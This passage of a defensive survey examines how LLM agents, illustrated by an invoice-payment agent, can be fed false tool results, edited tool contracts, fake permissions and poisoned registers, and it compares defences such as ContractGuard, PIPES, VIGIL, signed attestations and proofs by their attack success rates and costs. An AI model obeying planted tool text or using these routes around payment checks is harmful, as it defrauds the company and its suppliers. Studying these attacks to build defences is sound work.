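A tool can also return a false permission, such as a claim that someone has approved the payment. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, study a gate that hides high-risk tools from the model until the task needs them and the agent has the required authorisation. The model can't call a hidden tool, even if the text it reads persuades it to try.

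The gate relies on a contract for each tool, which lists what the tool needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. An attacker who edits the contract can open the gate without addressing the model, for example by describing the payment tool as the quickest way to produce an invoice summary.

ContractGuard, the proposed defence, makes three checks:

- It accepts a contract only with a trusted signature, and otherwise uses a stored reference copy or drops the tool.
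- It compares the important fields with the reference copy and restores any that differ.
- After a tool runs, it compares what the tool produced with its declared effects and discards anything undeclared.

If the invoice lookup tool reported "payment approved", the third check would discard the approval. It would still accept a false amount of $440, because the contract specifies only the kind of result the tool may return.

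Iyer and Babu tested ContractGuard in a simulation with 100 tools, eight of them high-risk. Their adaptive attacker knew the defence and tried all 256 combinations of changes for each target. With only the first check, or the first two, the attacker reached seven of the eight high-risk tools. With all three, no change gave access to a tool that the agent couldn't already use legitimately. In an earlier version, the attacker had kept a valid signature and deleted the authorisation requirement, so the researchers strengthened the second check.

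Two of the attacks were also tested on six commercially hosted models, including Claude Opus 4.8. They succeeded 100% and 88% of the time without ContractGuard and never with it. These results cover only the changes in the simulation. In real use, the third check runs after the tool has acted, so it can't reverse a payment. An attacker who replaces the reference copies defeats the whole system.

### Signed evidence that a step took place

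A company may want the agent to pay only after someone has confirmed the account and a manager has approved the amount. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) enforces this order with attestations. When a step finishes, the service that carried it out signs the result. The payment tool's policy lists the attestations it requires, and a checkpoint in front of the tool rejects any request without them.

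The same researchers' *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) explains how the system protects the record of earlier steps:

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(Hₙ ‖ σ ‖ result)

Here Hₙ is the hash after step n and σ is the signature on the next request. As in PoEM's ledger, changing an old entry breaks the chain, and a sequence number prevents replay. The signature on each request also covers the policy's name, so an attacker can't substitute a weaker policy.

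When several policies apply to one action, the action must satisfy all of them, so the lowest numerical limit applies. If the company allows payments up to $5,000 and the department up to $1,000, the agent can pay at most $1,000. This caps the loss from any single false amount.

The platform's developers tested it on 174 cases covering 11 kinds of attack, including stolen credentials, leaked data and unapproved tools. They also recreated published attacks on OpenAI's Atlas browser and GitHub's MCP server. The platform blocked every attack and raised no false alarms. Its checks took less than a millisecond when they didn't involve a language model.

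The 11 kinds don't include an approved service that returns a false fact. If the service that confirms accounts reads a falsified register, it still signs a valid attestation. The design also assumes that attackers can't alter the checkpoints or the central services that store keys and policies.

### What a proof about an agent skill covers

All these restrictions fail if the model can find a way around them. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, aims to rule this out for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for a particular task. Each skill has a manifest that declares its capabilities, such as reading files or connecting to a website. Metere makes no attempt to predict the model and assumes that it may request any action at any time. The property to prove is

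capabilities used in any run ⊆ capabilities declared in the manifest

The proof has three parts. The first analyses the scripts to find every effect they could have. The second shows that the software relaying the model's tool calls rejects undeclared ones. In the third, a solver searches for a sequence of calls, up to a fixed length, that would change something without an approved entry in the log.

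In Metere's worked example, a skill for summarising web pages declared two capabilities, but the first analysis showed that its script also wrote files to a cache. The operator had to declare the file writes or change the script.

For the invoice agent, such a proof could show that no text can make it delete records or send emails. It would not rule out a payment of $780, or a payment to the wrong account, because the manifest has to include payments. It also would not show that the payment follows from the evidence, which the solvers for reasoning steps are meant to check.

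The published software gives weaker assurance than the full method. By default, it searches the scripts for known patterns and tries sequences of calls one by one, which Metere considers practical for up to about eight calls. The worked example covers 100 calls, but with the solver Z3. Metere's system also stops asking people to approve irreversible actions once a skill has passed. A company should keep those approvals for payments, since the proof doesn't cover the amount or the recipient.

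### Checking data and actions before committing

PIPES, the defence by Kariyappa and colleagues, screens each tool output before the agent reads it. It checks whether each field or document contains the expected kind of content and whether the source has the authority to make the claims in it. In the researchers' restaurant example, the tags may describe the food but may not state the platform's rating. For structured tools, PIPES uses fixed descriptions of the fields, which the researchers expect tool developers to publish. For emails and web pages, it infers the expected content from the agent's previous steps. A language model makes these judgments, and in the tests the software removed whatever the model flagged.

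The researchers used a strong adaptive attack. The attacker could see the reasoning of both the agent and the defence, and had ten attempts to improve the false text.

| Agent's model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, PIPES | Ordinary tasks, no defence | Ordinary tasks, PIPES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.7% | 2.3% | 90.6% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.6% | 1.1% | 84.0% | 86.5% |

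In the invoice task, PIPES should remove a memo line that claims a new contract limit, because a supplier's memo has no authority over the contract. But it checks only the format of numerical fields and treats them as trusted. If someone has changed $560 to $440 in the database, PIPES accepts the $440. It might also remove a supplier's truthful note that the invoice was for $560, because the note contradicts the more trusted database. Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that PIPES checks a source's authority, not whether its content is true, and they left compromised tools and coordinated attacks through several fields to future work.

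VIGIL checks the agent's intended actions instead. One model derives a rough plan and a set of limits from the request alone. Another rewrites tool descriptions and replies to remove commands and false urgency. The agent then proposes several ways to proceed, and a verifier, also a language model, rejects any that break the limits or aren't needed for the request. If the verifier rejects one, the agent can try another, which CaMeL's fixed plan doesn't allow.

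Lin and colleagues tested this on 959 attacks by hostile tools. Some tools had descriptions that falsely called them compulsory or improved, and others returned fake errors or instructions. With Qwen3-max, 73.8% of the attacks succeeded against an undefended agent, 25.3% against CaMeL and 8.1% against VIGIL. When the verifier was removed from VIGIL, 45.1% succeeded. With Qwen3-max, VIGIL completed 74.5% of ordinary tasks, close to the undefended agent's 79.6%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, VIGIL completed only 40.8%, while the undefended agent completed 65.3%.

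These figures come from attacks prepared in advance, so they are weaker evidence than the PIPES results. An attacker who knows how the verifier works might do better. VIGIL also has no basis for rejecting a payment based on a false amount, since the user asked for the supplier's invoices to be paid.

### When two sources share an origin

Comparing a value with a second source can catch a false one, but it gives less protection if the sources share errors. Suppose the supplier register and the company's document archive each have the wrong account number for 1% of suppliers. If the errors are independent, both are wrong for about one supplier in 10,000. If a clerk copied the register entry from a letter in the archive, both are wrong whenever the letter is, which is for one supplier in 100, and comparing them adds no protection against a forged letter.

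An attacker can exploit this. A fraudster emails the accounts department with new bank details, and a clerk updates the register and files the email. When the agent compares the register with the archive, they match because both contain the fraudster's details. TriShieldRAG's three models had the same weakness. A defence called A-MemGuard compares an agent's memories with one another. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, it also depends on those memories being reliable as a group.

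CaMeL's labels wouldn't reveal the common origin. They record that one value came from the register and the other from the archive, but tracking starts only when a tool returns the data, so they don't show how it got into either source. The company would need to store the origin of each entry when someone makes it. For new bank details, it can avoid the problem by phoning the supplier on a number it had before the request arrived.

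### Keeping the rules and the register correct

Requiring accounts to come from the supplier register makes the register a more attractive target. Once a false account is in it, CaMeL's policy allows the payment and Authenticated Workflows can attest that the account matches the register. The company can reduce the risk by requiring two people to approve each change and holding the first payment to a new account for a few days. It also has to process genuine changes quickly, or staff will look for ways around the rule.

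Letting the agent's model write the policies is risky. Xu and colleagues tested Progent, in which the model writes its own policy for each request. Attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 models, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 43.8%. Larger models in the same family did worse because they followed planted instructions more often and their policies didn't make up for it. The largest model tested had only 35 billion parameters, so frontier models may write better policies.

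Even a carefully written policy can permit actions that are harmful in combination, a weakness that *SoK* also notes in CaMeL. If the policy allows payments of up to $600 each, the agent can pay both the $340 and $560 invoices and exceed the $800 contract limit. To prevent this, the payment software would have to keep a running total for each contract, and someone would have to update the limit whenever the contract changed.

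## What do these defences cost to build and run?

For an agent task with 20 tool calls, published figures imply that signing the tool results adds about 2 milliseconds, proving five document searches correct adds about 4 seconds, and proving three SQL queries correct adds about 165 seconds. The data providers do nearly all of this computing, and the agent's software checks the results in about a third of a second. The work of building and maintaining the system is harder to quantify. Every data provider has to take part, and someone has to maintain the keys, data formats, commitments and written rules.

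### A budget for 20 tool calls

Suppose the invoice agent closes a month's accounts with one supplier. It makes three SQL queries, five document searches and 12 other calls, such as reading emails, and every tool signs its result.

| Defence | Number | Provider's time for each | Provider's time in all | Agent's checking time in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 20 | 0.1 ms | 2 ms | 2 ms |
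| Search proof | 5 | 0.8 s | 4 s | 200 ms |
| SQL proof | 3 | 55 s | 165 s | 96 ms |
| Total | | | 169 s | 0.3 s |

Rajagopalan and Rao measured the signing times on an ordinary eight-core computer. The search times come from Avramov and colleagues, who used a 96-core server with 768 gigabytes of memory, and a GPU to prepare the index. The SQL times are averages that Namboothiry and colleagues reported for benchmark queries on a million-row database. Because the hardware and workloads differ, the total can't predict how long a real task would take, but it does show which steps add significant time.

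Proofs for the same eight calls could take from about 7 seconds to nearly 6 minutes, depending on which published figures apply. The search time above is for image vectors with 128 entries. In Atlas's test on text, a proof took 13.3 seconds, so five searches would take 67 seconds. With 960 entries per vector, five proofs would take about three minutes. Space and Time says its software proves simple SQL queries in under a second on a GPU, which would lower the total.

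The providers can shorten the wait by producing the proofs in parallel on several machines, but this doesn't reduce the total computation and may increase it. In a more demanding setting of Atlas, 16 processor threads cut the time for one proof from 18.6 seconds to 2.8. Running 16 threads for 2.8 seconds uses about 45 thread-seconds, more than twice the original work.

The computing is fairly cheap. At the GPU rental price in Solberg's tests of Sable, 6.4 cents for 92.5 seconds, the whole task would cost about 12 cents. This is a rough estimate because the proofs may need different machines. A thousand such tasks a day would keep about two machines busy around the clock. The providers pay for the computing while the company running the agent gets the benefit, so the providers would probably charge for it.

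Some checks that use no proofs also take longer than signatures. Rajagopalan and Rao's system can have a language model examine each call, which adds 150 to 500 milliseconds per call. Over 20 calls, that adds 3 to 10 seconds, about as long as the search proofs take or longer.

### Proving only a sample

If the agent's software requests proofs for a random 1% of SQL answers, the expected proving time falls from 165 seconds per task to 1.65 seconds. *V3DB* already produces proofs only when a client challenges an answer. The paper points out that secure hardware can't save work this way because it has to protect every search, whether or not anyone audits it later.

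The drawback is that most forgeries go unchecked. If the software checks each answer with probability p, the chance of catching at least one of k forged answers is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Share of answers proved | Expected SQL proving time per task | Chance of catching a single forgery | At least one of 10 | At least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 165 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 16.5 s | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
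| 1% | 1.65 s | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The calculation assumes that the software decides independently for each answer whether to check it, and only after receiving that answer. A provider that knew in advance which answers the software would check could forge the others without being caught.

Sampling at 1% works well against a provider that cuts corners on thousands of queries to save money. It does little against someone who needs only one false answer to get a payment through, since that person succeeds 99% of the time. Deterring a forgery worth $900 with a 1% chance of detection would require a penalty of about $90,000.

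Choosing which answers to prove by their consequences is safer. An invoice payment depends mainly on the list of invoices and the contract, so the company could require proofs of those two results every time and sample the rest. Based on the average SQL time and Atlas's time for text, the two proofs take about 68 seconds per payment.

The agent also needs the proof before it pays. Suppose the provider returns a thief's bank account instead of the one in the committed supplier table. The agent pays on Monday, and on Friday the company asks for a proof, which the provider can't produce. The company now has grounds to drop the provider and perhaps to sue, but if the payment is irreversible, the audit can only prevent later thefts.

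Later audits make more sense for mistakes that are easy to correct, such as a wrong figure in a draft report. The provider still has to keep each old version of its data for as long as a client may ask for a proof, because the proof refers to the version the provider searched.

### What the data providers have to supply

A company can't introduce most of these defences alone. The tool's server has to sign its results, and a provider that proves its answers has to run the proving software and publish commitments. If the invoice database offers proofs but the contract search doesn't, the agent may still compare a correct total with the wrong limit. Web proofs don't require cooperation, but they are slower than signatures.

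In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of 20 ways to monitor or control AI systems in use. The ratings are based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS as of May 2026.

| Mechanism | What the four vendors offered |
|---|---|
| Signed tool calls or reasoning | Anthropic and Google |
| Records of retrieved documents and citations | All four, but without cryptographic evidence of where the documents came from |
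| Models running in attested secure hardware | None through its model service, though Google and AWS rent out such hardware |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of the model's computation | None |

The signatures in the first row let a vendor confirm that its own model produced the material a developer sends back in the next request. Anthropic signs blocks of the model's reasoning, and Google signs reasoning and tool calls. Google's Gemini 3 Pro rejects the request if a required signature is missing. But outsiders can't check these signatures independently, and the signatures cover what the model wrote, not what a tool returned.

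Ansari rated this kind of signing as deployable now and expected other vendors could adopt it within 6 to 12 months if a regulator required it. A second rater put it one step lower on the four-step scale. Ansari attributed the absence of zero-knowledge proofs to the computation they require, which the paper puts orders of magnitude above what is commercially viable. The rating predates FlashProve, which still needs at least 72 times the GPU time of ordinary software.

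### Integration and keys

Rajagopalan and Rao give one of the few published measures of integration effort. They connected their system to nine agent frameworks and protocols, including MCP, LangChain and CrewAI. Each adapter took 200 to 500 lines of code and required no changes to the protocols.

Besides the adapters, which are the smaller part of the work, the system needs four central services: a register of agents and their public keys, a store of policies, a router for signed messages and a log. These have to run reliably, because the checkpoints get their keys and policies from them. The company also has to connect the system to its existing staff accounts, so that the log shows which employee an agent was working for.

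Each tool gets its own key pair automatically when it registers, so staff don't have to hand out keys. Sessions use temporary keys that expire, so someone who steals one can't use it for long. An administrator can revoke longer-lived keys in the register.

Maxwell's Epistemic Guard takes a simpler approach and derives five key pairs from one master seed. It uses different keys for different kinds of evidence, such as a user's confirmation and a tool's result. The software offers no way to sign the model's own prose or untrusted text from a tool. A single seed is easy to back up, but anyone who steals it can recreate all five key pairs.

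### Keeping the byte format stable

Every program that handles signed data must keep it in the agreed canonical form. If the database signs an amount as 560 and a gateway rewrites it as 560.0, the agent's software will reject a correct invoice.

Epistemic Guard sorts the fields of each record and rejects the values "not a number" and infinity, because programs in different languages handle them differently. A company that adds a new tool or updates a library should test that both sides still produce identical bytes.

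Defences may also need rework when the underlying protocol changes. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required*, the MCP release of July 2026 removed sessions, including the header that carried the session identifier. Any defence that included this identifier in its signatures, to stop someone from reusing a reply in another session, now needs a replacement for the identifier. Rajagopalan and Rao's system keeps its own session identifiers and sequence numbers outside the protocol, so such changes should affect it less.

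### Indexes, commitments and records

The company has to decide how often the provider publishes a new commitment and, for a document search, updates the index. Hourly updates create 24 times as many versions to publish as nightly ones, and to keep if clients may ask for proofs later.

Someone also has to run the signed bulletin or public log that lists the latest commitment, and decide what the agent does when the bulletin or log is unreachable.

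Hu and colleagues warn that receipt logs, which hold evidence of past actions, can contain sensitive text or identifiers that link records to people. They recommend storing as little as possible, restricting access and setting a deletion date. The company needs to keep the logs long enough to defend a disputed payment.

### Writing and maintaining the rules

A company that wrote a separate rule for each of 1,000 employees using each of 50 tools would have 50,000 rules. Rajagopalan and Rao's policy language lets teams inherit rules from their department and the company. They say the number of policies then grows only with log M + N, for M users and N tools.

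That estimate is too low if teams need their own policies, because the logarithm counts the organisation's levels, not the teams at each level. With 1,000 employees in teams of ten, and ten teams to a department, the company would need 100 team policies, 10 department policies, one company-wide policy and 50 tool policies. That makes 161 policies, which are still far easier to maintain than 50,000 rules.

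Inheritance also carries a risk in this system, because a missing policy adds no restriction. If someone accidentally deletes a department's $1,000 payment limit, the company's $5,000 limit applies instead, and no signature check fails. The payment software should therefore block payments when an expected policy is missing.

Formal checks need the same kind of upkeep. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces tools that reduce the manual work, for example by using the customer's own test questions to improve a policy. In its documentation, AWS also tells customers to add a separate filter for prompt injection, because Automated Reasoning checks validate manipulated input as it stands.

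### What happens when a check fails

A failed check may be caused by an attack, or by an expired key, a changed number format or an overloaded prover, and staff have to find out which. Rajagopalan and Rao's log records the reason for each refusal, such as an invalid signature or a missing approval, without revealing the full policy to the caller.

Reviewing false alarms can cost more than the computing. Basu's receipt system, NabaOS, flagged 4% of correct answers in tests. At that rate, a company with 500 correct payments a day would have to review 20 of them. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take more than three hours a day.

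NabaOS lets the developer choose whether a failed check blocks the answer, adds a warning or lets the answer pass. Basu recommends blocking for an agent that trades on financial markets and warnings for a general assistant. Blocking is clearly the right choice for payments, but the company then needs someone to handle urgent cases. The check gives no protection if staff get used to overriding it.

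Retries need their own safeguard. When a payment request times out, the agent can't tell whether the bank has already paid, and resending it may pay the supplier twice. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Deploying MCP 2026-07-28 Servers on AWS* notes that the new MCP release doesn't make such actions safe to repeat, and describes a design that stores results in a database so that a repeated request gets the earlier result.

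### Products and draft standards

Several companies released products for signing agent actions in 2026, but most of the products sign permissions or actions, not the data an agent reads. PYMNTS's *Proof launches x401 so AI agents can prove who they represent* describes a wallet in which a person reviews and signs the terms of a payment on their own device. If the agent later changes the amount or the recipient, the signature no longer matches, which would stop the agent from altering an approved payment. The signature wouldn't help a manager who approves $780 because the invoice amount in the database is too low.

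Biometric Update's *Nuggets, Innovation Labs advance governance for autonomous AI agents* reports on an open-source package for LangChain agents that checks each tool call against a signed permission and issues a signed receipt for every call it allows. Proofs of the data itself are rarer. IPTF's *Space and Time* describes a service that returns SQL results with a zero-knowledge proof to both blockchain programs and ordinary software.

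There is no agreed standard for signed tool results. The main proposals are still drafts:

- Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, proposes signatures for MCP messages and tool descriptions, along with protection against replay. The proposal wraps existing messages and leaves the core protocol unchanged. Sharif renewed the draft in August 2026, and it expires in February 2027.
- The IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), an individual draft hosted by the internet's main standards body, defines receipts for decisions to allow or refuse a tool call. To protect privacy, a receipt leaves out the raw request and its sensitive parameters. An auditor who had only the receipt couldn't read the amount of a payment from it.
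- Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025) is a draft specification for a gateway that signs messages and also checks tool calls and responses.

Receipt formats are still changing. According to Figuera, version 0.4 of Agent Receipts added signatures by the tool's server, and version 0.10 added encryption. A company that adopts a format now will probably have to convert its receipts later, or keep the old checking software for as long as it needs them.

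Providers can also withdraw a product. AWS's *Services in Full Shutdown* lists July 31, 2025 as the closing date of QLDB, a database with a cryptographically verifiable history of changes. AWS published instructions for moving to Aurora PostgreSQL. Vanhove (2024), of Microsoft, which sells a competing product, points out that Aurora keeps detailed audit logs but lacks cryptographic verification. Customers who relied on QLDB's verification therefore had to rebuild it elsewhere or do without. AWS's list gives no reason for the closure, so the closure isn't evidence that customers found verification too expensive.

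### The case for simpler controls

Basu argues that signed receipts are a better use of effort than zero-knowledge proofs for interactive agents. A proof shows that a particular model produced the answer, but that model can still make things up. Basu thinks users of personal assistants rarely worry that someone has swapped the model and instead want to know whether its claims are true. Receipts help by showing whether those claims match what the tools returned. They also work on any computer, while the proofs Basu considered took minutes and needed specialised GPUs.

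Basu compared NabaOS with other inexpensive ways to catch false claims, using the same scripted scenarios.

| Method | Errors caught | False alarms | Added time | Added cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model twice and compare | 45% | 12% | 3–5 s | $0.03 |
| Compare the answer's meaning with the tool output | 52% | 18% | 1–2 s | $0.01 |
| Search for suspicious patterns | 35% | 8% | 2 ms | None |
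| Small trained classifier | 68% | 10% | 50 ms | None |
| NabaOS receipts | 91% | 4% | 12 ms | None |

Basu designed both the test and the winning system, and real errors may be harder to spot than the scripted ones. Still, the results support the claim that a record of the tool calls is more useful than a second check of the text.

The argument is weaker against proofs of database queries, because a SQL proof, unlike a receipt, would expose a missing invoice. Basu's comparison doesn't cover these proofs. Basu notes that a system could combine receipts with zero-knowledge proofs.

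A company that runs its own database has another reason to use simple controls. The same staff would operate the database and the prover, so a proof adds less than it does with an outside provider. Restricting write access, requiring a second person for changes and storing a signed hash of the table elsewhere each night would cover many of the same risks without a new proof system or a provider's cooperation.

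### Matching the cost to the task

| Task | Proportionate checks | Approximate added time |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise invoices for a person to read | Receipts, and a comparison of the figures with the tool output | 12 ms per answer |
| Look up data in the company's own systems | Signed results and restricted write access | 0.2 ms per call |
| Run thousands of routine queries at an outside provider | Signed results, with proofs for a random 1% | 0.6 s of proving per query on average |
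| Pay an invoice using an outside provider's data | Proofs for the invoices and the contract, completed before payment | About a minute |
| Change a supplier's bank details | A phone call to a known number and a second approver | Several minutes of staff time |

A minute's delay would make a chat assistant tiresome to use, but it hardly matters for an invoice due next week. Setting up SQL proofs for a few $20 payments a month would cost more than the company could lose, while a company that relies on rented databases to make large payments every day can spread the engineering cost over those payments. For new bank details, the phone call is worth more than any of the proofs because they can't show that the account number is genuine.
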